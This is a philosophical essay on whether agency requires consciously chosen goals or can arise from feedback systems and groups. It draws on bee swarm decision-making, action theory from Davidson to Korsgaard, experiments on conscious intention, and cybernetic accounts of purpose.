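# Whether agency requires conscious goal-setting or can be located in collective feedback systems

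## What is being asked, and the terms it depends on

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. People are the standard example because they form goals, think about how to reach them, and then act. Philosophers disagree about whether bacteria, insect colonies and companies are also agents, and much of the disagreement is about what it takes to have a goal.

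Suppose a woman decides to move house because her flat has become too small. She lists what she needs, visits six places, compares them and signs for the one with the garden. If a friend asks why she moved, she can explain her reasons.

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides, and the queen leaves the hive with about half the workers. This swarm clusters on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a cavity to live in. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino, who described this process in American Scientist in 2006, filmed a swarm that spent three days searching in July 1997. The scouts reported 11 possible sites by dancing on the surface of the cluster. No site stood out during the first half of the search. Then one site drew more and more dancers, until every dance in the last few hours was for that site. No bee had inspected all 11 sites and chosen one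 for the swarm.

In outline, both stories start with the lack of a suitable home, go through a search and a narrowing of options, and end in a choice. Biologists have described the swarm in the same words as the woman. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) mention that others had called swarms "collective brains", but themselves treated it as an open question how well a swarm works as a decision-making agent. Such descriptions prove little on their own, because people tend to see beliefs and desires even in animated objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* cites Heider and Simmel (1944) on this tendency.

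### Three requirements in one picture

The woman fits the familiar picture of an agent and the swarm does not, but that picture contains three separate requirements. Her goal is conscious, since she knows she wants a bigger home; she chose it for reasons; and a single centre, her own mind, made the decision. The three requirements are met together in someone moving house, so they are easy to mistake for one condition, but in other quite ordinary cases some are met without the others.

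The philosopher Donald Davidson considered a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste but isn't aware of that aim at the time. Davidson held that the cook still acts intentionally, as long as he would have reasoned his way to adding the spice had he been aware of what he wanted and believed. Much of an experienced driver's use of the pedals is similar. In both cases, one person acts for reasons without having a conscious goal at the time.

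A thermostat has a single centre of control, because one switch determines whether the boiler runs, but it has no awareness and no reasons. A parish committee that votes to mend the roof before replacing the heating has reasons, which are recorded in the minutes. Yet no one member made the decision, and the treasurer who pays for the roof may have voted to replace the heating first.

A conscious goal without reasons is also easy to find. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins knows which one she is reaching for but has no reason to prefer it. A conscious goal without a single centre is much harder to illustrate, which may be part of the picture's appeal. Everyone experiences things from one point of view, and it takes some argument to show that there could be experience without a single point of view.

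Human agency involves much more than these three things. Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, calls the human kind "full-blooded agency" and includes in it long-term planning, a special knowledge of what one is doing, a readiness to give reasons when asked, and responsibility for the results. Something that lacks these features could still be an agent. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, criticizes philosophers for taking human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler.

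### Goals and feedback

In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that has effects, such as a fire that burns a log. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, ants that build a nest or a cat that stalks a bird act in a sense that the fire does not. A long tradition also sets intentional human acts, such as knitting a sweater, apart from what fires and animals do. A workable definition has to exclude the fire without deciding in advance whether the ants are agents. This report therefore defines an agent as a system that does things in pursuit of goals. The dispute is about what more, if anything, agency requires.

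Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards a certain state and gets back on course after a disturbance, whether or not anything represents that state. According to Ferrero, a goal-directed agent usually works round obstacles, does not give up at the first interference, and stops on reaching the goal. The agent need not make a constant effort. A sailor with a fair wind, for example, only has to watch the course and be ready to correct it. But a marble in a bowl also meets this definition, because it returns to the bottom after a push. Ferrero would like to exclude physical systems that simply settle into equilibrium, but leaves open whether outward behaviour is enough to distinguish them or whether a goal-directed system must contain some representation of its goal.

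Goal-setting means choosing or revising a goal, not just having one. A thermostat at 20 degrees has a target, but the householder set it. The woman could drop the idea of moving and build an extension instead. The swarm is harder to classify, because it chooses which cavity to occupy but seems unlikely ever to reconsider whether to have a home. This may not matter much to whether it is an agent. Harry Frankfurt argued in an influential 1971 article that persons differ from other agents because they reflect on their own desires and want to have some of them and not others. Even this demanding view of the human will allows for agents that never assess their goals.

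Feedback can be negative or positive. In negative feedback, the gap between the actual state and the target state drives action that shrinks the gap. If a room is at 17 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, the boiler turns on, then turns off once the room reaches 20. In positive feedback, a change produces more of the same change. A scout bee brings recruits to a site, some of them bring further recruits, and support for the site grows faster and faster.

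Biologists often use "feedback" more broadly. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, a paper on insect colonies, defines negative feedback as any reaction that tends to stabilise the system. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* mentions crowding among cockroaches under a shelter as an example. Crowding can limit the number of animals there even though no particular number is the target. A system can therefore have plenty of feedback in the biologists' sense without giving any reason to attribute a goal to it, so the narrower definition, which requires a target state, is more useful here.

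Positive and negative feedback together can produce a choice. Positive feedback alone is fast, but as *Collective decision-making in microbes* explains, it can build support for whichever option turns up first while a better one lies undiscovered. Negative feedback slows the process and lets support for the weaker options decay. The result is a distributed decision, a choice that arises from interactions among parts, none of which surveys the options and chooses for the whole.

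Seeley and Buhrman define decision making as a process that selects one course of action from several, without mentioning a chooser. By that definition, both the swarm and the committee make decisions. An important difference is that each committee member, unlike each bee, can look at every option before voting.

### Two senses of "conscious"

The demand for a conscious goal is ambiguous. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain or the taste of coffee. Block thought phenomenal consciousness could not be defined without circularity, so one can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational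 control of action and speech. Block did not treat the speech condition as necessary, because he wanted to allow for access consciousness in animals such as chimpanzees.

Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight: they report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet correctly guess whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. Block argued that such a patient lacks both experience of the line and access to the information, since he can't use it until someone prompts him to guess. To illustrate access without experience, Block imagined a "superblindsighter" who prompts himself. The knowledge that there is a line comes to him ready for use, without any visual experience. Block offered this as a conceivable case and did not claim that anyone has superblindsight. To illustrate experience without access, he described someone deep in conversation who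 realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On his account, she experienced the noise all along, but it became available for reasoning and report only at noon.

The difference matters for groups because access consciousness depends on how a system can use information. A firm whose sales target shapes its budget, public statements and next plan at least resembles a system with access to its goal, but this gives no reason to think that there is something it is like to be the firm.

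### Joint action and group agents

"Doing something together" also has two meanings. In joint action, several individuals act together, each with intentions about what they are doing, as when two neighbours carry a sofa upstairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* treats it as hardly controversial that such activity exists; the dispute is over what distinguishes it from a mere collection of individual acts. A group agent is a collective that itself meets the conditions for being an agent, whatever those are. There is no reason to think that the two neighbours form a third agent. A housing association that has bought and repaired flats for forty years, under rules that outlast its members, is a more serious candidate.

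Most theorists of joint action hold that it requires shared intentions, but Salomone-Sehr argues that people act together when their activities conform to a plan that helps explain why they conform. They do not need elaborate intentions about one another. This account is much less demanding, but it may still exclude the bees, since it is hard to say what plan the scouts follow before a site is chosen. There is also no evidence that any scout has intentions about the swarm's decision. So while the neighbours with the sofa act jointly without forming a group agent, the swarm, if it is an agent, seems to be a group agent whose agency does not rest on joint action.

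### The argument

With these terms in hand, the familiar picture yields a short argument against the swarm.

1. Agency requires goals.
2. A system has goals only if it consciously sets them.
3. Only a unified mind can consciously set goals.
4. So feedback systems and groups are not agents.

The conclusion needs the further assumption that no feedback system or group is a unified mind. It also has to be limited to systems that are only feedback systems, because people contain feedback systems too. On one model of motor control, outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the brain predicts the path of a movement, compares the prediction with the intended path and with sensory feedback, and uses the comparisons to adjust the movement.

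Hardly anyone denies that agency requires goals. Even Ferrero, who avoids defining agency, considers some kind of purposiveness necessary to it. But *wuwei*, or "nonaction", in the *Daode Jing* can be understood as an ideal of acting consciously but without a goal, and some philosophers locate agency in a power to initiate action, which an agent may exercise for no reason and without prior intent. Neither position does much to strengthen the case that the swarm is an agent, because having a goal is the requirement it seems most likely to meet.

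Most opponents attack the second premise, which requires a system to set its goals and to do so consciously. Defenders of minimal agency reject both requirements. They define an agent without referring to mental states, as an individual distinct from its surroundings (individuality) that is the source of some of its exchanges with them (interactional asymmetry) and does better or worse by some norm (normativity). Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who proposed this definition in 2009, count bacteria as agents whose goal is to go on existing. Those who explain purpose by negative feedback require even less. Daniel Dennett's followers take what he called the intentional stance. They treat a system as rational, assign it beliefs and desires, and consider this justified where it predicts what the system will do.

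Davidson's cook is a less expected problem for the second premise. On the standard theory of action, an action is an event that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. Proponents often add that these states need not be conscious at the time, so a philosopher can accept the standard theory and still reject the second premise as worded.

Those who believe in group agents reject a different premise, the third. They can grant that goal-setting takes something like reasoning but deny that the reasoning has to happen in one mind. They might cite a board that proposes a target, hears objections and amends the target under fixed procedures.

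The strength of that premise depends on what "consciously" means. If it refers to phenomenal consciousness, it is plausible that only a unified mind qualifies, but the second premise becomes hard to believe because it is unclear why having a goal should depend on what it feels like to set it. If it refers to access consciousness, the second premise looks more reasonable and the third much less so, since information can be available to a system for reasoning and control without being held in one place. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense of the word. Block warned about arguments in which some premises about consciousness are true of one phenomenon and some of another.

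Refuting the argument would not show that the swarm is an agent. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which would exclude bees whether or not they are conscious. Most proponents of the standard theory also require an agent to have the right internal representations, so successfully predicting the swarm's behavior would not be enough.

### What depends on the answer

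The answer most immediately affects how we explain a system's behavior. Ferrero remarks that it would be a practical mistake to dodge a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball. You can dodge a ball if you know its trajectory, but with a dog you need to know what it is after, because it will change course when you do. Whether a colony or a market is more like the ball or the dog affects what an observer should expect it to do when conditions change.

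The question also affects who can be held responsible. A person who chases you owes you an explanation, but a dog does not. If a company is the kind of agent that can owe an explanation, it makes sense to blame the company for a chemical spill. If it is not, only particular people can be blamed, and when each of them did only something small, their blame may add up to less than the harm warrants.

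Something has interests if things can go well or badly for it. If a system has goals of its own, frustrating them might be bad for the system itself and not only for whoever relies on it, though nobody supposes this is true of a thermostat. Interests and responsibility need not go together. A dog has interests but owes no one an explanation, and it is conceivable that a company should answer for a spill even if it has no welfare to protect.

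## Whether a goal must be consciously chosen

The argument against the swarm depends on the premise that a system has goals only if it consciously sets them. The leading theory in the philosophy of action does not support this premise, even though most of the field is about people who know what they are doing and why. The theory requires an agent to have intentions, but not to be aware of them or to have chosen what she intends.

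The theory goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). The two disagreed about a good deal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them jointly with a standard conception of action. On this conception, intentional action is basic, and anything else a person does is her action because of something she does intentionally. Suppose she comes home and flips a switch, which lights up the room and alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. Alerting the burglar is still her action, because the same event was intentional under another description, "flipping the switch". The conception also ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason. She wanted light and thought the switch would provide it, and she could have reasoned from those two premises to flipping it.

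Davidson added that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but only the desire for a haircut explains it, and Davidson thought this could only be because that desire caused Larry to go. This addition turns the standard conception into the standard theory, which requires that the agent's mental states cause the action in the right way. A minority of philosophers try to distinguish the two desires without appealing to causes. They might point out that Larry would have gone for the haircut even if Gus had run out of soda, but would not have gone for the soda alone.

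### The climber's grip

The words "in the right way" are there because of the problem of deviant causal chains, which Davidson illustrated with a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he has not let go intentionally. Most philosophers would add that he has not done anything at all.

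One repair is to require that the intention cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. Another is to require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A man letting go of a rope on purpose would have opened his hands further if the rope had been sticky, and he would have dealt with a safety latch if he had noticed one fastening the rope to his hips. The frightened climber's hands would have loosened in the same way regardless. Davidson doubted that any such condition would be enough, and he despaired of spelling out how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional.

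Di Nucci (2013) draws a more radical conclusion in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. He argues that the case troubles us because the climber has lost control of his hands. Control therefore looks necessary for action in its own right, and a theory that defines actions by their mental causes leaves it out. He admits that a defender of the standard theory might still account for control in causal terms. The sensitivity condition is one such attempt, and where it succeeds, it does so because it takes in how the movement would respond to change as well as what set it off.

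The climber also shows that being conscious of a goal and then moving in a way that fits it is not enough for agency. He is fully aware of what he wants, and his body then does what he wants, yet he has not acted on his goal.

### Intentions without awareness

Davidson's cook is the reverse case, since he acts on an aim he is unaware of. Davidson did not believe that people deliberate every time they act intentionally. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, goes a little further with examples of people who seem to act purposefully without having any purpose in mind, such as someone who whistles while working or scratches out the eyes in a photograph of a rival.

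It is unclear how many of our actions could be like the cook's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that few philosophers would accept that all of them might be, and that philosophers rarely ask how often an agent must be aware of her reasons, or whether reasons she is not aware of must at least be accessible to her. Davidson's own condition, that the cook could have reasoned his way to adding the spice, concerns accessibility. In Block's terms, the cook's aim need not be access-conscious while he stirs, but it has to be the kind of state he could use as a premise. A bee may fail this condition, even though it does not require a felt or noticed goal.

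The standard theory also doesn't require people to choose their goals. Davidson remarked that a person may intend to build a squirrel house without having decided to, deliberated about it or formed the intention at any particular moment. In fact, the idea that people choose all their goals raises a problem. Choosing is something a person does, so on this theory she does it with some intention. But if she intended from the start to choose the squirrel house, she already had the goal she was supposed to be choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele's solution is that she intends to settle what to do, and settles it in favour of the squirrel house.

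This seems right about decisions, but it means that she brings a goal to every choice, namely to settle the question. If she could have that goal only by choosing it, she would have to make an earlier choice, and another before that. Some goals must therefore be unchosen. One could stop the regress by holding, as some opponents of the standard theory do, that people can initiate a choice spontaneously, with no prior intention. But anyone who does so can no longer appeal to the standard theory to support the premise.

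### Frankfurt's spider

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt objected that causal theories distinguish actions from mere happenings by what came before the movement. On such theories, a person could lose all connection with her movements at the moment they begin and still count as acting. Frankfurt held that whether her movements are actions depends on whether they are under her guidance while they occur.

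Frankfurt started from purposive behaviour, whose course can be adjusted to compensate for interference. For him, the adjustments must not be explained by whatever explains the interference, which seems to require a separate mechanism that can correct the behaviour. A marble in a bowl arguably has no such mechanism. The mechanism need not do anything on a given occasion. As Di Nucci recounts, Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill at a speed and in a direction that suit him. The driver never touches the controls, but he is ready and able to intervene, so the car moves under his guidance.

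Behaviour can be purposive without being an action. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, and a mechanism in her body corrects their width, but she does not widen them. Frankfurt proposes that a movement is an action when the agent herself guides it, not merely some mechanism inside her.

Spiders can be agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements are directed at getting it from one place to another. If someone carries the spider across, it covers the same distance without acting. Frankfurt held that this is the same contrast as the one between a person who raises her arm and a person whose arm someone else lifts. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* argues that because spiders neither deliberate nor have intentions, intentions cannot be what distinguishes their actions from movements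 they merely undergo. Since the difference is the same in people, the lecture concludes, intentions cannot be what makes it in people either.

*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions whether spiders lack intentions and directs readers to research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders approach their prey by detours during which they temporarily lose sight of it, which looks much like planning. But Frankfurt's argument works with any creature that acts and has no intentions, and it would be surprising if no such creature existed.

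A better objection is that the contrast between doing and undergoing is not the same in spiders and people. Perhaps people have a second, richer way of acting, distinguished by their intentions. Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) gives Frankfurt some support. Nagel thought that the question of what action is arises for the spider and also for the small unconscious movements people make during more deliberate activity, such as shifting in a chair while reading. If those movements are things people do, then even human action doesn't always require intention. The critic can still say that intention distinguishes one kind of action, but the spider would then be an agent of another kind.

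Frankfurt's harder problem is to say what makes guidance the agent's own. As *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* points out, the structure of the web also guides the spider's steps, and if someone straps you to an exercise bike and turns the wheels, the wheels guide your legs. Frankfurt needs a way to exclude the web and the wheels, and another to exclude whatever adjusts the pupils. He cannot say that guidance is the agent's own when the agent intends it, because the spider example was meant to show that intention is unnecessary. His account also leaves unclear whether a thermostat guides anything, since it too makes compensating adjustments. He gives a good reason to drop awareness and choice from the definition of agency, but does not say what must replace them.

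### Choosing what to want

Several philosophers have put something like goal-setting at the centre of their theories of agency, including Frankfurt in his 1971 article on persons. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. Frankfurt says that someone has a second-order volition when she wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her, and he considers such volitions essential to being a person.

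Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same physical craving. One hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The other addict may have the same conflicting desires but has no view about which should win. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a term he also applies to all very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires.

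Frankfurt describes wantons as agents, although they never ask whether their desires are worth having. A wanton may still reason well and deliberate at length about how to get what he wants. Wantons are therefore a counterexample to the premise that agency requires choosing one's goals, even though Frankfurt did much to show why such choices matter.

In 1992, David Velleman argued that Frankfurt's observation reveals a flaw in the standard theory. If a person can always disown the desires that cause her to act, then an explanation in which those desires cause her movements may leave her out entirely. Velleman concluded that the standard theory describes at best a defective kind of action and misses "human action par excellence". To include the agent, he looked for a motive that nobody could disown while deciding what to do, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. On his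 view, this desire plays the role of the agent.

Mele objected that no desire could play the agent's role, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He also argued that an addict who takes the drug while hating the desire for it is still taking part in what he does, though badly, so there is no need to describe him as absent. For Mele, a human agent is just a human being who acts, and the standard theory was meant only to explain what it is to act intentionally. Whether a more elaborate version can explain self-controlled or wholehearted action is a further question. This reply seems fair. Velleman may be right about what people do at their best, but the standard theory does not fail because it leaves that out.

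In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Michael Bratman (2000) writes that people are purposive agents, "but more than that". They reflect on their motives, make plans in advance, and see themselves as carrying projects through over time. A plan to take a law degree settles one question, raises others, such as how to pay the fees, and rules out options that don't fit with it. Bratman also counts general policies about how much weight to give certain considerations when deliberating as plans. For instance, a person might have a policy of giving no weight to revenge. When that policy guides her, she is governing herself and not just giving in to her strongest desire.

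Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay and later changes his mind, seeing no way to compare the two values on either occasion. Each decision expresses something he cares about, so he governs himself each time. He governs himself less fully over time than if he had kept to his first decision, but he remains an agent throughout. Bratman also wants to explain self-governance by how plans and policies fit together and guide thought, without what he calls a little person in the head pulling the strings. If he is right, even an agent who sets goals need not have a separate part that sets them.

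Christine Korsgaard makes the strongest claim of the group. On her view, to act is to make yourself the cause of an end. You have to take means that work, and the movement has to be your doing rather than that of some force inside you. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, reconstructs her argument. Human beings can step back from their desires and ask which to follow, so they need some principle for choosing. Someone who identified only with her successive impulses would be "a mere heap" of them, not an agent. By acting on principles, people make themselves into agents, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. She compares the result to a state, whose constitution authorises certain officials to speak for the whole.

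Garnett is not persuaded that an agent must identify with a principle. He takes from Frankfurt the case of a mother who concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption but finds, when she has to sign the papers, that she cannot do it. She sides with her desire to keep this child without adopting any principle about mothers and children in general. It is hard to see why she would stop being an agent at that moment. Garnett adds that a person can step back from a principle just as she can from a desire, so it is unclear why identifying with a principle would be more secure.

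The dispute concerns creatures that can reflect. Kohler (2021), in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, explains that Korsgaard's theory also covers other animals, whose instincts serve as the principles of their will. Korsgaard (2010) denies them only "normative self-government", the capacity to be moved by the thought that one ought to do something. Bratman adds planning to a purposive agency that people share with animals, whereas Korsgaard thinks that a being who can reflect can act only on some principle. She would regard a person who acted as a spider does as a failed agent, but she would not regard the spider as one.

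O'Brien's comparison of a cat and a child illustrates how consciousness could matter to agency even if choosing a goal does not. The cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog and retreats. The child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, thinks that it would be wrong to take it, and decides not to. Only the child treats anything as a reason or sees more than one option. O'Brien tentatively suggests that both may still be intentional agents, partly because both have experiences, and how things strike them guides what they do. The cat, for example, finds the pigeon attractive without choosing to want it. O'Brien concedes that agents without any experience may be possible.

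### Experiments on conscious intention

Some psychologists and neuroscientists have argued that conscious intentions have little effect even on what humans do. In the best-known experiments, which Benjamin Libet described in 1985, volunteers flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot circling a clock face and reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. Averaged over about 40 movements, it began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, while the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before. Libet inferred from this gap that people do not consciously initiate their movements.

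That inference assumes that the start of the readiness potential is the start of a decision. Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) proposed instead a model in which neural activity *x* changes in each small time step Δ*t* by (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t*, plus random noise. *I* is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, activity would level off at *I*/*k*, just short of the threshold for moving, but random fluctuations eventually carry it over. Researchers who line up their recordings by the moment of movement and average the activity before it will always find a rise, because they have selected the stretches that ended in a crossing. The smooth rise in the average therefore does not show that anything was decided when it began.

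Schurger's team tested the model by interrupting volunteers with clicks at unpredictable times and asking them to respond as fast as they could. The model predicts that the fastest responses will come when brain activity is already near the threshold, and the recordings before fast and slow responses showed this difference. This is good evidence about movements people have no reason to make at one moment rather than another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most everyday decisions are not like that, so neither Libet's result nor the model easily applies to them.

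In a 2008 study by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, volunteers chose between a left and a right button, and the team could predict the choice from brain scans several seconds before the volunteers reported making it. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That suggests an early bias, but falls well short of showing that the choice had already been made. In all these studies, the experimenters had explained the task and the volunteers had agreed to it, so the movements carried out a goal that the volunteers had consciously adopted at the start of the session.

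Daniel Wegner argued that conscious intentions preview actions but do not cause them. In his 1999 experiment with Thalia Wheatley, a student and a second person, secretly working for the experimenters, moved a cursor together over a picture of small objects. On some trials the second person forced the cursor to stop at a particular object. The student heard the object's name over headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students were more inclined to feel that they had intended the stop when they heard the name 1 or 5 seconds beforehand. People can evidently feel responsible for something they did not do if a matching thought comes shortly beforehand. This finding concerns only the feeling of having intended an action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common objection that intentions may usually cause the intended actions even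 if people sometimes misjudge when they have done so.

Much the same applies to the studies that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked. The shoppers were wrong about one cause of their choice, but they knew they were trying to find the best pair. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour largely by interpreting it, but accepted that these interpretations are often correct.

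### Goals without awareness

Research on goal priming is more relevant to agency than Libet's work, because it concerns what people pursue and not just when they move. John Bargh and colleagues (2001) gave some participants a word puzzle containing words such as "succeed" and "strive", and gave others a puzzle with neutral words. The first group did better on later puzzles. In another of their experiments, participants heard an instruction over an intercom to stop working on a word task. Of those who had seen the achievement words, 57 per cent carried on, compared with 22 per cent of the others. One would expect this persistence if the words had given people a goal.

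In a 2010 review, Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts proposed that the brain can select a goal outside awareness when a cue brings an outcome to mind together with something positive. In one of their experiments, students squeezed a handgrip with more effort after words about exertion, flashed too briefly to read, were paired with pleasant words.

Goal priming has a poor replication record. Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) repeated Bargh's puzzle experiment with 98 participants and found no effect. A second attempt, with 66 participants and a delay that was supposed to strengthen the effect, found none either. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies of word priming and found a small average effect, about a third of a standard deviation, which publication bias did not seem to explain. But Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications from the wider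 field of social priming and found that 12 of the 18 involving an original author produced a significant effect in the expected direction, while none of the 52 by independent teams did. The independent replications deserve more weight than an average over published studies, because such an average can inherit the studies' flaws. It would be rash to treat goal priming as proof that unconscious goals steer much of what people do.

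Even if the effect were reliable, it would not show that the goal itself was unconscious. Participants in these studies were typically unaware that the words had influenced them, but people can be fully aware of a goal without knowing where it came from. For example, someone may feel hungry after walking past a bakery they didn't notice. A study would need to show that people pursued the goal without knowing that they wanted to do well, which is much harder to establish.

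Defenders of the ordinary view reply more generally that most automatic actions are routines that serve conscious long-term goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who changes gear without thinking about it, but does so to reach a destination she has in mind. The reply works well for Libet's volunteers, and it also covers Bargh's puzzle-solvers, since they had agreed to do the puzzles. It does not fit the participants who carried on after the instruction to stop. If that result is sound, they were pursuing something that conflicted with following the experimenter's instructions.

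The reply also assumes that consciously adopted plans make a difference, which has better evidence than goal priming does. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of whether people who already have a goal do better when they also plan when and where to act on it. On average, planning improved results by about two thirds of a standard deviation. But the experiments varied whether people made a plan, not whether they were conscious of it, so they do not show that awareness caused the improvement.

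Some long-term goals also probably begin without a conscious choice. Davidson noted that a person may come to have an intention so gradually that she cannot say when it happened. A teacher might start by reading job advertisements out of curiosity, then put off a training course, then stop buying things for her classroom. When a colleague asks about her plans, she might realise for the first time that she has been meaning to leave since the spring. By then, much of what she has done has served a goal she never consciously set.

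## Purpose explained by feedback

If the teacher never chose to leave her job, what made leaving her goal? One answer is the pattern in her behaviour, since she kept drifting in one direction and would probably have found a way round anything that got in her way. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed that purpose is a pattern of this general kind, and that some machines show it too. Teleology, which means explaining things by their ends, had a bad reputation because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. If the three were right, a system such as a torpedo can have a goal without consciously setting it.

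### From anti-aircraft guns to purpose

Gary Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* traces self-correcting devices to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who needed a steady flow of water for a clock. He kept the water in the supply vessel at a constant level, much as a float and valve refill a toilet tank. James Watt's governor of 1788 similarly regulated the speed of steam engines. As an engine sped up, a pair of spinning weights flew apart and partly closed the steam valve.

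Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow came to the subject during the Second World War, while trying to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where a plane would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

Wiener and Bigelow had also noticed that machines controlled by feedback can overshoot, overcorrect and swing more and more wildly. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) recounts that Wiener asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same, and Rosenblueth immediately said yes. Some people with damage to the cerebellum look well at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Doctors called this purpose tremor. The three men suggested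 that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, a hypothesis that physiologists could investigate. But the fault that these machines and patients share does not settle whether a machine has a purpose in the way a patient does.

Rosenblueth and colleagues studied objects only from the outside, by how an object and its surroundings affect each other. They defined behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer could detect. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in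 this sense, but a clock is only active, because its hands go round without heading for any final condition.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is corrected along the way by signals from the goal. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for correction, so it is purposeful but not teleological. Some corrected behaviour also involves prediction. An amoeba only follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The three men thought that people might differ from other mammals in how many such predictions they can combine.

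Conscious choice has a modest role in this account. When a man decides to drink from a glass, he selects the purpose and the movement follows automatically, without his telling particular muscles how much to contract. On this view, a decision is one way to start purposeful behaviour, but the behaviour is purposeful because of how it runs after that. Frankfurt later made a similar point about guidance.

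The torpedo's rudder responds to signals it receives in the present, so nothing in the future has to act on it. The "final condition" is only where this process leads. Rosenblueth and colleagues went further and declared that purpose is independent of causality. Nahas finds this very odd, and thinks they most likely meant that causes belong to the study of an object's inner workings and purposes to the study of its outward behaviour.

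### A heater that never reaches its target

Consider a heater that closes half the gap between the room and 20 degrees at each step. If the room starts at 12, the gap is 8 degrees, so the temperature rises by 4 to 16. It then rises by 2 to 18, by 1 to 19, and so on, ever closer to 20. If *T* is the temperature now, the temperature at the next step is

*T* + ½(20 − *T*).

A small change to the device produces something like purpose tremor. Suppose it can cool as well as heat, and it corrects by two and a half times the gap. Starting from 12 degrees, the room goes to 32, then 2, then 47. The device still responds to the gap and corrects in the right direction, but it corrects by so much that the gap grows each time.

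Now go back to the original heater and let the room lose 1 degree per step through the walls. The rule becomes

*T* + ½(20 − *T*) − 1,

and the room goes from 12 to 15, 16.5 and 17.25 before settling at 18. At that point the heater adds 1 degree at each step and the walls lose it again. Is the heater's goal 20 or 18? If a goal is the final condition, as in the 1943 definition, it should be 18, because that is where the room ends up. But the same paper describes feedback as control by the margin of error relative to a goal, and the heater responds to the margin between the room and 20.

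Someone who had only a record of the temperatures could not tell whether the heater was directed at 18 or 20 degrees, because a heater that closes half the gap to 18 in a room that loses no heat would produce exactly the same series. To find out, she would have to insulate the walls and see whether the room climbed to 20, or open the heater and check its setting. If the setting was 20, that would be the better answer, because the setting stays the same when the weather changes, while the resting temperature changes with it, falling to 16 if the room loses 2 degrees per step. So a system can be directed at a state that it never reaches.

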